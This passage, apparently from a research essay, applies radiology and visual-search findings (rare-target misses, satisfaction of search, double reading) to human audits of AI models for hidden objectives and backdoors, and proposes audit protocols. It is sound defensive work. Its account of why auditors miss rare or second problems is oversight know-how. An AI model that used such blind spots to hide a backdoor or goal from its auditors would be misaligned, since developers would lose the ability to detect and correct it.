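The reader with the strict cut-off misses 90 per cent of the targets but makes only 95 mistakes in total, compared with 1,587 for the other reader. The high miss rate arises because the calculation treats a missed target and a false alarm as equally bad, not because of the reader's eyesight, training or effort. If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, that weighting offsets the 99 non-targets for every target, and the best cut-off returns to 0.

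Radiologists seem to make some such allowance. For the clinical readings in the American study, with a d' of 1.4, a c of 0.16 and a prevalence of 1 per cent, the formula implies that the radiologists treated a missed cancer as about 80 times as bad as a false alarm, though they presumably didn't calculate this. The figure would be higher at the usual prevalence of 0.3 per cent.

When targets are rare, relaxing the criterion adds many false alarms for each extra target found. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 50 have cancer. Radiologists with the sensitivity and specificity from the half-cancer list would find about ten more cancers than with those from the original Swedish screening, but would recall about 3,100 more healthy women. In an audit, each false alarm takes up the time needed for an experiment. With a cut-off of 0, the reader in the table would send 1,655 entries for follow-up,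 and about 19 in 20 would be harmless. At an hour each, checking all of them would take one person most of a working year.

### What this predicts for audits

In the human auditing games described earlier, at least 60 per cent of the models had a planted problem, and the auditors knew they were likely to find something. If auditors respond to rarity as radiologists do, their success in such games overstates how well they would do on models that are nearly all sound.

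The radiology figures allow a rough guess at how many more bad models auditors would miss when bad models are rare. In an exercise where half the models are bad, an auditor with a d' of 2 might catch 84 per cent of the bad models and wrongly flag 16 per cent of the sound ones. The radiologists' criterion was 0.44 higher in the clinic than in the laboratory in the American study, and 1.15 higher in screening than on the half-cancer list in the Swedish one. If the auditor's criterion rose by the same amounts when only one model in a hundred was bad, sensitivity would drop to about 71 or 44 per cent, and false alarms to about 7 or 2 per cent. These estimates assume that prevalence explains the whole difference in both studies. They also assume that models with natural problems are as easy to recognise as those with planted ones, which is doubtful.

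The effect may also be weaker for whole models than for the entries on a display. People in the experiments learned how rare targets were by searching one display after another. An auditor who examines a dozen models a year can't learn much that way, so has to rely on what colleagues say and expect. Reed and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when they changed only what radiologists were told about how common abnormalities were, although they did not test very low numbers.

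In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) gave participants 40 or 50 practice displays to get them used to rare targets before the main task. An auditor working through a feature list can pass that many harmless entries in a few minutes. The prevalence effect is therefore likely to begin within a single audit, even when the auditor firmly believes the model is bad.

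### Bursts of common targets

The prevalence effect is hard to remove. In 2007, Wolfe and others tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped. The researchers interrupted the search with short runs of displays in which targets were common, and told people after each display whether they had been right. This raised detection when targets became rare again, but also raised false alarms.

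Becker and colleagues improved detection without the extra false alarms. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, with a target in 10 per cent of displays. Some also had a burst of 50 displays halfway through, with feedback and a target in half of them. Others saw 50 extra displays scattered through the task, all with a target and feedback. Both methods improved detection of the ordinary targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. In a later experiment with scattered displays and two possible targets, the hit rate rose from 68 to 76 per cent.

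However, the benefit was limited to the kind of target shown in the extra displays. In another experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and the extra displays contained only one of the two. People got better at detecting that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that the improvement came from drawing people's eyes towards shapes resembling that letter, not from making them inspect more of the display or lower their standard for calling something a target. A final experiment indicated that feedback alone did not explain the benefit, which came from making targets seem more common.

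Airport software already inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and tells screeners immediately after they detect one that it was a test. In a simulated breast-screening task, however, inserted targets did not improve sensitivity over double screening, according to the full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Audit teams could insert displays from models with known problems into an auditor's ordinary work and reveal the answer after each one. These displays should be as varied as possible, because auditors who repeatedly see a planted feature about reward models will probably get better at noticing that kind of feature and no better at noticing a backdoor. Inserted displays would also let teams measure misses, which a later section covers.

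### Stated costs and graded scores

The best cut-off depends on how harmful each kind of error is, so whoever commissions an audit should say how much a miss matters. Some evidence suggests this can work. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately with unequal rewards than with equal ones, but that prevalence still influenced them more than reward did.

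A ratio of 99 to 1 is hard to apply while reading a list of features, so it is easier to tell auditors to follow up anything with at least a 1 per cent chance of being a real problem. Few people can tell a 1 per cent chance from a 3 per cent one, so the cut-off will not be exact, but the instruction makes clear that auditors should expect to be wrong most of the time and will not be blamed for it. The organisation must also pay for the experiments. If it budgets for only 50 follow-ups, auditors will soon try to avoid false alarms, whatever their instructions say.

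Auditors could give each entry a suspicion score instead of choosing a cut-off, and someone else could then decide how far down the ranking to investigate. An experiment by Taylor and others, which Becker and colleagues describe, supports this idea. People had to pick the item that most resembled the target on every display, rather than say whether a target was present. The prevalence effect disappeared, and people often picked the target when there was one.

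This method is useless for an airport queue because it selects something in every bag. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, in which people said whether the item they had picked was a target, the prevalence effect came back. That is a good reason not to have the searcher make the second decision. In an audit, the auditor could name the five most suspicious entries on each display, and a colleague or an automated experiment could test all of them. Testing that many entries takes time, but an audit has no passengers waiting, and an AI agent can run many of the experiments.

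Gur's reanalysis suggests that people's ratings change with prevalence, so a score of 30 in an exercise full of bad models may not mean the same as a score of 30 in a routine audit. Teams should therefore use scores to rank entries within an audit rather than apply a fixed threshold across audits. Scores will also be missing for entries further down the list if an auditor stops early.

### A fixed minimum of inspection

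Experiments offer little support for preventing early stopping by requiring a minimum amount of looking. In the review by Becker and colleagues, neither making people wait before responding nor presenting each display in two halves eliminated the tendency to miss rare targets more often. Other researchers tracked participants' eyes and showed them, as they searched, which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. The participants did not search more thoroughly and missed just as many rare targets. Filming people improved their detection overall, but the gap between rare and common targets remained.

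These results weaken the case for the previous section's proposal to remind auditors of strong entries they have not opened. The reminder may still help, because opening an entry is deliberate and recorded, whereas people only partly control where their eyes go. But a reminder can't make auditors read the entry carefully, and neither can a minimum time on the entry, because their minds can wander throughout.

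Requiring a minimum amount of work is likely to be better than requiring a minimum number of minutes. The auditor could be asked to write a line about what each of the 50 strongest features responds to, or to choose the most suspicious feature in every ten. The auditor can't do either task without reading, and the second rules out the answer "nothing here". A team could test such a rule against ordinary reading by planting a few dozen features, as long as they were kept rare.

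## Does finding one problem make the next one easier to miss?

Besides missing problems because they are rare, auditors may miss one because they have just found another. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. *Why we still miss breast cancers* gives the example of a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. Her mammogram showed a dense mass there, which was cancer. A later CT scan showed a second cancer, in the left breast. Radiologists went back to the mammogram and saw an asymmetry in that breast that was missed on the first reading.

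A single case can't show that the first tumour caused the miss, because the reader might have overlooked the asymmetry anyway. To find out, researchers need to compare how often people find the same abnormality with and without another one nearby.

### An artificial nodule

Tuddenham in 1962 and Smith in 1967 suggested that radiologists who find an abnormality feel satisfied that they have understood the image, and stop searching. But nobody tested the idea in a laboratory for more than 20 years. Adamo and colleagues, who reviewed the later research, cite an estimate that misses that follow a first finding account for up to a third of errors in some kinds of radiological reading.

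*Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1990) introduced what became the standard test. Radiologists read the same X-rays with and without a simulated nodule, and the researchers scored only how accurately they detected real abnormalities elsewhere on the image. Radiologists detected these less accurately when the nodule was present.

The group's next experiments cast doubt on the idea that radiologists stop searching early. In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1991), ten observers spent 46 seconds on a typical chest X-ray. They found the nodules after 18 seconds on average and the real abnormalities after 25. Their total time was the same whether an image had two abnormalities, one or none. *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1998) tracked the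 eyes of 20 radiologists. When they missed a real abnormality, they had looked at it for 7.8 seconds if the image also contained a nodule and for 7.5 seconds if it did not.

In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues had 20 radiologists read 64 digital chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. Unlike in earlier studies, the nodule did not make the radiologists less accurate, but it did make them more reluctant to report anything else. In signal detection terms, their criterion became stricter while their discriminability stayed the same. The radiologists did not spend less time on the images. When the researchers reanalysed their early data, they found the same reluctance alongside the loss of accuracy. They do not know why the loss of accuracy has disappeared.

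### Stopping early

Researchers have proposed three explanations for satisfaction of search, and more than one may be right. The original explanation is that people stop searching too soon. Berbaum's timing experiments seemed to weaken it, but *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that total time is a poor test because it includes the time people spend examining their first find. The paper cites a later study by Berbaum's group that used CT scans, which readers view as a stack of slices. Readers spent nine seconds longer on the slices around an added nodule and 12 seconds less on all the others, so their total time hardly changed even though they had cut short the rest of the search. Most of these readers were still in training.

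Other evidence for early stopping comes from simpler searches. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who searched for less time after a first find were more likely to miss a second target, even after the researchers controlled for differences in general attentiveness. In another, people who expected a second target searched longer. But an eye-tracking study found that people rarely stopped immediately after the first find.

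Stopping a search early can be sensible in other settings. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* compares it to picking blueberries. The best time to leave a bush is when its yield drops below the average for the field, even though some berries remain. A radiologist who followed this rule would leave some tumours unreported before moving on to the next patient.

### Looking for more of the same

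The second explanation is that finding one target makes people look for similar ones. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 kinds of target, people missed fewer second targets when they shared the first one's colour or category, such as a gun and bullets. They missed fewest when the two targets were identical. Even then, finding the first target still caused some misses, so similarity can't be the whole explanation.

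Experience may weaken this bias. In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) tested 34 people with experience of breast imaging and 42 students on computer-generated mammograms. Each mammogram contained up to two lesions, which were masses or calcifications (small calcium deposits). Participants found 52.2 per cent of lesions that appeared alone but only 29.6 per cent of the matching lesions when they had already found another.

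Students found 36.7 per cent of second lesions when they were the same kind as the first, and 18.9 per cent when one was a mass and the other a calcification. Experienced readers found 29.4 and 29.8 per cent, but they took longer to find a second lesion of the other kind, 5.7 seconds after the first compared with 3.9 seconds for one of the same kind. The researchers suggest that experienced readers switch quickly between masses and calcifications because they know the two can occur together. However, the images may have been too artificial for expertise to help much. Every mass was a copy of the same mass, and experienced readers found no more lesions overall than the students did.

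### Attention used up

The third explanation is that a first find occupies attention and memory needed for the rest of the search. People are more likely to miss a second target if they look at it 0.2 to 0.5 seconds after looking at the first. Clutter around a target also makes it harder to find when it is the second target, but not when it is the only one.

*The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search* (Gorbunova, Kozlov and colleagues, 2019) found that giving people something else to remember did not make them miss more second targets. In the first experiment, 30 students searched for two targets, with or without having to remember the colours of four squares. After finding the more obvious target, they found the second 49.6 per cent of the time without the memory task and 49.2 per cent of the time with it. Two further experiments, in which people had to remember shapes, gave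 the same result. If memory were the limiting resource, the extra task should have caused more misses, so these results count against that explanation. Attention could still be the limiting resource.

Adamo and colleagues have tried to combine the three explanations. They propose that the first target becomes a mental picture of what to look for. While people hold it in mind, it draws their attention to similar things and takes up mental capacity, and it fades if they keep searching. Results from the virtual mammograms gave this theory mixed support, because it predicts that experienced readers should also have missed more lesions of the other kind.

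### Faces in a forest

Hollingworth and colleagues provide the strongest recent evidence for early stopping. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles, whose dense, tangled lines resemble breast tissue. For 36 scenes, they made three versions, with an obvious face, a faint face or both, and each participant saw one version of each scene. Another 24 scenes contained one obvious face or none. Participants clicked on every face they found, said whether it was happy or angry, and kept searching until they chose to stop. They had 30 minutes for all 60 scenes.

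Sixty lay people did the full experiment online. Eighteen radiologists at a conference in Vienna did a version half as long.

| | Lay people | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious face found, alone | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| Obvious face found, beside a faint one | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Faint face found, alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Faint face found, beside an obvious one | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Time before giving up, faint face alone and missed | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
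| Time before giving up, obvious face found and faint one missed | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |

The lay people gave up almost four seconds sooner when they had already found a face. Their times exclude the seconds they spent reporting a find. Because of a programming error, those seconds could not be subtracted for the radiologists, so the radiologists' last figure is too high. Hollingworth and colleagues estimate that it should be about 17.5 seconds.

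The researchers also measured how long each lay person kept searching after finding an obvious face that was the only one in the scene, which ranged from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. People who searched longer found more of the faint faces in scenes with two faces (a correlation of 0.54), and finding one face reduced their detection of faint faces less (a correlation of −0.32). The second correlation is better evidence, because patient people probably find more faint faces in any scene. But it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people in the size of that reduction, and the researchers did not assign search times.

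The results for radiologists are much less certain. A pilot study had suggested that the experiment needed about 40 participants, but only 18 radiologists took part, and each saw only six scenes with two faces. Their drop from 68.5 to 50.0 per cent amounts to 20 faces out of 108. It is larger than the lay people's drop, but the difference could be due to chance or time pressure, since the radiologists used almost all the time they had. The experiment also didn't show how radiologists search X-rays. The results do suggest that medical training does not protect people from satisfaction of search in general.

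### Why a simple comparison exaggerates the effect

To study what happens after a first find, many researchers compared how often people find a faint target when it is alone with how often they find it after finding an obvious one. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) explain in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* that this comparison is biased.

Excluding some displays from the analysis can create the appearance of satisfaction of search when there is none. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 displays, each has an obvious target that people find 90 per cent of the time and a faint one that they find 65 per cent of the time, and finding one has no effect on finding the other. People will find both targets in 585 displays and only the obvious one in 315. If they happen to find the faint target first in 117 of the 585, a researcher interested in second finds will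 leave those 117 out. That leaves 468 successes in 783 displays, or about 60 per cent. This is lower than 65 per cent because the 117 excluded displays were all successes, and the researcher removed them from only one side of the comparison.

Becker and colleagues instead calculate what the second figure should be if a first find makes no difference. Let p be the share of faint targets that people find when these are alone. Let q be the share of double finds in which the obvious target came first. Then:

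expected rate = pq / (pq + 1 − p)

The numerator represents displays in which people find the obvious target and then the faint one. The denominator also includes displays in which they find only the obvious one. The chance of finding the obvious target is a factor in every term, so it cancels out.

For the lay people in the forest experiment, p is 0.583. They found both faces in 46.7 per cent of scenes with two, including 41.1 per cent in which they found the obvious face first, so q is 41.1/46.7, or 0.88. p times q is 0.513, so the expected rate is 0.513/(0.513 + 0.417), or about 55 per cent. The observed rate was 46 per cent. The corrected effect is therefore nine points, compared with 12 under the biased comparison of 58 and 46 per cent. For the radiologists, the expected rate was 66.3 per cent and the observed rate was 47.4 per cent.

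The correction can matter much more than this. In two experiments by Becker and colleagues, with 59 students in total, the old method showed a significant effect, but the correction eliminated it in both. In a third dataset, from another laboratory, the effect shrank but remained. Some of the smaller published effects may therefore be spurious, including some that researchers have used to argue for one explanation over another.

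Berbaum's experiments don't have this bias, because they counted every response about the real abnormality, regardless of the order in which radiologists found things. The comparison of 58.3 with 48.1 per cent in the table above doesn't have it either. But counting everything can't separate the effect of finding the first target from the effect of its presence.

Measures of satisfaction of search also depend on how well people find a single target. In *Great expectations*, these measures therefore differed between two groups with different instructions, even though the groups found both targets about equally often, in 56 and 53 per cent of displays that contained two.

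### Remedies that failed

An earlier section recommended a checklist of named threats because a checklist helped people find loosely defined targets. A checklist seems less useful against satisfaction of search. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, found no satisfaction of search among 20 readers who used one. But these readers were much less accurate than readers in an earlier study who had described their search aloud (area under the ROC curve of 0.68 versus 0.75). The researchers concluded that they could not recommend the checklist.

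An earlier checklist may have failed to help because readers had to turn away from the image to use it. In *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2016), 20 radiologists therefore went through a checklist aloud while looking at the image. An added nodule still made them much more reluctant to report other abnormalities.

Making some abnormalities easier to see can lead radiologists to miss more of the others. Contrast agents are dyes that make certain organs stand out on an X-ray. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues note in *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen* that radiologists who use these dyes report abnormalities outside the intestine less often, even though those abnormalities are visible without dye. The dye may draw their attention to the bright areas and away from everything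 else.

Computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious places, has mostly failed as well. Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007), in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, simulated a perfect version that always marked the added nodule and nothing else. The 16 readers reported more nodules than readers in an earlier experiment without the marks. But adding the nodule still made them less accurate on the other abnormalities, lowering the area under the curve from 0.68 to 0.65. The marks pointed only to the nodule, so they gave no direct help in finding those other abnormalities.

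### Remedies that worked

In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2000), twenty observers said aloud what they were looking at and what seemed suspicious. When they did, the nodule no longer reduced the area under the curve, although a more detailed analysis still found a small effect. The researchers think that talking may have made the observers search more deliberately.

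The most successful laboratory remedy was removing the first target. People missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared as soon as they found it than when it stayed on the display. Giving the first target a distinctive colour, so that people could easily ignore it, also helped. In another experiment, the search ended when people found one target, and the same display returned without that target after a few others. Adamo and colleagues report that people then found the remaining target as often as if it had been alone from the start.

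These experiments used simple displays of letters and similar shapes, and Adamo and colleagues call for more research on hiding abnormalities that a radiologist has already marked. *Why we still miss breast cancers* recommends that radiologists survey the whole image systematically before they concentrate on the main finding, a precaution that needs no new software. The open-ended first pass proposed earlier for audits would serve the same purpose.

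### What a first find could do to an audit

Auditing games provide little evidence about satisfaction of search, because most of them end when a team finds the planted problem. Nobody planted a second problem in the same model to see whether auditors would miss it.

Hollingworth and colleagues list features of their task that may have encouraged people to stop early. The faces blended into the background, so people could not tell when they had finished. Faint faces were very hard to find, the searches were long and tiring, few scenes had two faces, and time was limited. Audits share most of these features, and models with two hidden problems are presumably even rarer than scenes with two faces. Early stopping is therefore probably a greater danger for auditors than for people in simple letter searches.

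The first finding may also be harmless. In radiology, satisfaction of search does the most damage when the first finding is a false alarm and the missed abnormality is a cancer. Auditors often come across harmless oddities, such as the hidden-objective model's belief that it was 2025. An auditor who has spent a day explaining one may feel that they already have the audit's result.

An auditor who keeps searching after finding one problem may look only for similar ones. Suppose an auditor discovers that a model flatters its users. The obvious next step is to open other features about praise and agreement. If the model also has a backdoor triggered by a certain date format, the relevant feature will seem to be only about dates, and the auditor will have less reason to open it than before finding the flattery.

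It is harder to say whether a first find would use up an auditor's attention. The best laboratory evidence concerns lapses of about half a second, while an auditor may take minutes to read an entry. But a first find does take time away from searching, because somebody has to spend days running experiments and writing a report.

An organisation can also be satisfied too soon. One serious problem may delay a model's release, so the people who commissioned the audit may see no reason to continue it. The developers then retrain the model and check that the known problem is gone. A second problem could remain in the retrained model without anyone having searched for it.

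### Searching again without the first find

Nobody has tested the following proposals on audits. They are inferences, mostly from experiments with much simpler displays.

The first is to hide what the auditor has found and search again. Once the auditor has recorded a suspicious feature, the software could replace it in the list with the next strongest entry. It should also hide features that respond to the same thing, since one problem often activates several. In the hidden-objective model, for example, hiding only one of the features about reward-model biases would leave others to draw the auditor's attention. Hiding too many could remove evidence of a second problem, so the auditor should be able to restore them. The second search should come after some unrelated work, as it did in the experiment where the display returned later.

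Deleting a known problem is harder in a text display, where a single sentence may mention both problems. Greying it out would be safer, and the experiment with the distinctive colour suggests this might be enough.

The second proposal is to have another auditor explain the first finding. The original auditor could then return to the search immediately instead of spending days on experiments. But separate oddities can have the same cause, as the chocolate and the atomic numbers did in the hidden-objective game, so the two auditors should compare notes, though only after the second search.

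The organisation should also set aside separate time for the renewed search before the audit begins. Otherwise, work on the first problem will probably use up the remaining time. As with rare targets, extra time may not be enough by itself, so the auditor should have a specific task, such as naming the five most suspicious remaining entries. Scoring those entries would help with the reluctance that Berbaum's group found in 2015, because the auditor would not have to decide whether a second problem was worth reporting.

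Developers who repair a model can do something similar on a larger scale. A successful repair removes the first target, so they should have the new version audited from the beginning instead of only checking that the old problem has gone. Retraining can also introduce new problems, which is another reason for a full search.

Researchers could test for satisfaction of search in auditors by copying Berbaum's design. They would add a subtle suspicious entry to some feature lists, and both that entry and an obvious one to others. No auditor should see both versions of a list. If finding the obvious entry lowered detection of the subtle one from 58 to 48 per cent, as in the forest experiment, they would need roughly 390 lists of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At a minute per list, the reading would take 13 hours. If only one list in ten contained a planted entry,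 it would take 130 hours, which a dozen auditors could complete in less than two weeks.

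## How much does a second reader add?

The remedies so far try to make one person search better. Breast screening in Europe also uses double reading, in which two readers, who are radiologists or specially trained radiographers, examine every mammogram. In the United States, one reader is the norm. Double reading finds more cancers, but the gain is limited because the two readers tend to miss the same ones.

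### Three ways to settle a disagreement

A programme with two readers needs a rule for when they disagree. Under the most lenient rule, either reader alone can recall the woman. Under consensus, the two discuss the case and decide together. Under arbitration, a third reader or a small group decides. Some English centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall, to keep the recall rate down.

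*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) compared several rules on the same 106,093 Dutch examinations. Two radiologists read each examination, and two radiographers, the staff who take the images, read it separately from the radiologists.

| Readers and rule | Sensitivity | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 63.9% | 1.24% |
| Two radiologists, consensus | 68.6% | 1.36% |
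| Two radiologists, either can recall | 68.8% | 1.39% |
| One radiologist and two radiographers, any can recall | 75.2% | 1.96% |
| Two radiologists and two radiographers, any can recall | 76.9% | 2.04% |

Consensus gave almost the same results as the lenient rule, because the radiologists still recalled a woman if one of them insisted after discussion. They dropped only 25 recalls after discussion, one of which would have found a cancer. The gain also depended on who the second reader was. Two of the eight radiologists were breast specialists, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that the second reader added under consensus. Individual sensitivity ranged from 51.5 to 75.0 per cent, so the best radiologist working alone did better than the average pair.

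Arbitration reduces recalls much more, but it also reduces the number of cancers detected. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes another Dutch study, in which either reader could recall a woman. Sensitivity was 83.1 per cent, and the readers recalled 3.3 per cent of women. The researchers later asked third readers to settle the disagreements. Had their decisions been applied, the recall rate would have been 2.2 per cent and sensitivity 76 per cent.

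Two readers with arbitration can find more cancers than a single reader while raising fewer false alarms. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women in the English programme. The first readers wanted to recall 4.76 per cent of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19 per cent. After arbitration, the programme recalled 4.08 per cent. It found 7,055 cancers, including 627 that only the second reader had spotted. The first reader spotted cancer in about 0.80 per cent of the women screened, and the second reader added about 0.08 per cent, or one extra cancer for every 1,280 or so second readings. There were also about 6,000 fewer false alarms than the first readers would have caused alone. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of double reading, because the arbiters probably dismissed a few cancers that a single reader would have recalled.

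Other evidence supports this. In *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, Taylor and Potts pooled 17 studies that compared double with single reading. Overall, double reading increased both cancer detection and recalls. With arbitration, it raised the odds of detecting a cancer by 2 to 15 per cent and lowered the odds of recall by 4 to 8 per cent (confidence intervals). The effect on recalls varied considerably between studies.

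Taylor and Potts measured detection and recall rates. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) estimate sensitivity and specificity by pooling three studies of double reading with consensus or arbitration. Sensitivity was 83 per cent with two readers and 75 per cent with one, and specificity was 96 per cent with two and 95 per cent with one. These estimates have wide margins of error. The guideline panel saw no difference in accuracy between consensus and arbitration. Ten panel members voted to call the benefits of double reading small, and nine voted to call them moderate.

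### Doubts about the extra cancers

The three studies behind those figures used film. Digital mammography finds more cancers than film did, so it may leave fewer for a second reader to add. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, which covers 28,636 women in Spain, is often given as a reason to doubt that a second reader helps. Two readers found 148 cancers and one reader would have found 137 in the same women, so the 11 extra cancers can't be due to differences between groups of women. The P value of 0.768 means that chance alone would produce differences this large about three times in four, but that is the P value one gets by treating the women as separate groups.

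Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, found a clearer gain in 99,013 digital examinations from the Netherlands. Either reader could recall a patient, and neither knew the other's decision. The first reader found 616 cancers, and the second added 82 more along with 530 false alarms. The second reader therefore raised about 6.5 false alarms per extra cancer, compared with fewer than four per cancer for the first.

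The more serious doubt is whether the extra cancers matter. In the English data, 30.5 per cent of the cancers that only the second reader found were ductal carcinoma in situ, which has not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22.0 per cent of the rest. The invasive ones were smaller on average (14.2 versus 16.7 millimetres) and had reached fewer lymph nodes. Coolen and colleagues also found that a larger share of the invasive cancers found by the second reader were of the lowest grade. Screening is meant to find cancers early, but some of these tumours might never have made the woman ill.

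These studies can't settle the question, because every woman in them had two readers and nobody knows what would have happened with one. The Spanish paper lists 27 interval cancers for single reading, which is the 16 that occurred plus the 11 that the second reader found. That total is correct only if all 11 would have appeared before the next screening. The European panel found no estimates of the effect on deaths.

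The doubt is weaker for audits. A second auditor will also tend to add the fainter findings, since both auditors find the obvious ones, but a faint sign on an activation display need not mean a minor problem. A backdoor that barely registers on ordinary inputs could be a model's worst fault.

### Seeing the first reader's answer

A second reader who knows the first reader's decision may just go along with it. Smith called this alliterative error in a 1967 monograph on errors in radiology. Screening software in England can hide the first decision, but many centres leave it visible. Cooper and colleagues used this difference in a study of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres, all of which arbitrated disagreements.

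When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7 per cent of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8 per cent if it was hidden. These figures are adjusted for age, reader and centre. The unadjusted figures for all women were 67.0 and 61.4 per cent. When the first reader decided against recall, second readers recalled about 2.3 per cent of women whether or not they could see that decision. Seeing the first reader's decision therefore seems to have made second readers more likely to agree with a recall, but not with a clean result.

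When the second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman, the case usually skips arbitration because the two readers agree. After arbitration, the programme recalled 4.16 per cent of women when the second reader could see the first decision and 3.96 per cent when it was hidden. It detected cancer in 0.86 per cent of women when the decision was visible and 0.88 per cent when it was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance.

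The centres may also have differed in other ways. First readers had no second opinion to copy, yet they recalled fewer women at centres where the second reader was blinded (5.09 versus 5.35 per cent).

The Dutch study without arbitration found that blinding had a larger effect. Sensitivity was 75.5 per cent when second readers knew the first reader's decision and 83.1 per cent when they did not, and blinded pairs recalled more women. When either reader can recall a woman alone, the second reader adds recalls only by disagreeing with a first reader who found nothing. Dutch second readers may therefore have been reluctant to contradict a colleague who had seen nothing, a reluctance English readers apparently did not share.

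Seniority also influences how often second readers agree with the first. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied 11 readers and 83,265 examinations in Scotland, where second readers could choose to look at the first opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were, and less often with those who were less experienced. The researchers found no effect on cancer detection, but some pairs had read little more than 100 cases together, and the study did not count interval cancers.

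### Reading in opposite orders

In England, the two readers of a mammogram usually work through cases in batches. If both tire towards the end of a batch, they will miss cancers in the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues tested a remedy in CO-OPS, a randomised trial with 1,194,147 women at 46 centres (*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, 2016). In half the batches, the second reader worked in the opposite order to the first, so that each would be fresh for the cases the other read last.

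Having the two readers view cases in opposite orders made no difference. Readers detected cancer in 0.88 per cent of women with opposite orders and 0.87 per cent with the same order, and they disagreed equally often. The result was the same at centres that blinded the second reader. The trial was large enough to make a gain of more than four detected cancers per 10,000 women unlikely.

This is probably because there was no decline to offset. Individual readers found as many cancers at the fortieth case as at the first, although they recalled fewer women as they went on (4.6 per cent, down from 6.4). A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, but *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* followed the same readers through up to 200 cases without a long break and again found no loss of sensitivity. If readers become stricter as they go on, they may sometimes find fewer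 cancers. The researchers cite a Norwegian study in which the number of cancers found fell by about 5 per cent over the first 100 cases.

Longer periods of work do seem to cause mistakes. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of trainees on shifts of more than ten hours, in which serious discrepancies affected 2 per cent of reports from the last two hours and 1 per cent of earlier ones. An auditor who investigates a model all day works more like these trainees than like someone reading one batch of mammograms.

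Order could matter in an audit even without fatigue, because auditors rarely finish a feature list, whereas screening readers finish every batch. If two auditors both start with the strongest feature and stop at entry 60, neither will see entry 190. The second auditor could start further down the list or sort it differently, for example by how unusual each feature's activity is for that kind of input.

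### Misses that two readers share

How much a second reader adds depends on how often the two miss the same things. Suppose each misses a share m of all targets. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a target is m². If their misses have a correlation of ρ, it is

both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

The extra term is the covariance of the two readers' results, counting a miss as 1 and a hit as 0. It follows that the second reader catches a share (1 − m)(1 − ρ) of the first one's misses. For two readers who each miss 30 per cent:

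| Correlation of misses | Both miss | Share of the first reader's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

Women in the study by Coolen and colleagues had 866 cancers, including interval cancers. The first reader missed 250 of them (29 per cent), and the second reader caught 82 of those 250 (33 per cent). If both readers missed cancers equally often, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.54 between their misses.

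Some of the 168 cancers that both readers missed were probably not visible yet, so more readers would not have found them. If half were not visible, the correlation for visible cancers was about 0.37. This is still far from independence, even though neither reader knew the other's decision. Blinding keeps readers from copying each other, but both can still miss the same cancer because it is hard to see.

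### A different tool for the second auditor

Two auditors with the same tool, training and feature labels are likely to share many misses. Suppose a tool fails to display a fifth of hidden problems, and each auditor independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each auditor then misses 30 per cent of the problems, and together they miss 21 per cent. Even ten auditors with this tool would miss 20 per cent. If the second auditor instead uses a tool that fails as often as the first but independently of it, the pair misses only 9 per cent.

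Real tools will fall somewhere in between, because some causes of failure affect them all. A sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder may both fail to reveal a backdoor if neither auditor tries its trigger. The second auditor should therefore choose inputs independently as well. The second auditor could also work without a display. In the 2025 auditing game, one team found the hidden objective through features, and another found it by searching the training data.

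A wrong feature label can easily lead both auditors to the same mistake. The software could hide the labels from the second auditor, who would judge each feature from its example texts, or it could show that auditor labels written by a different language model.

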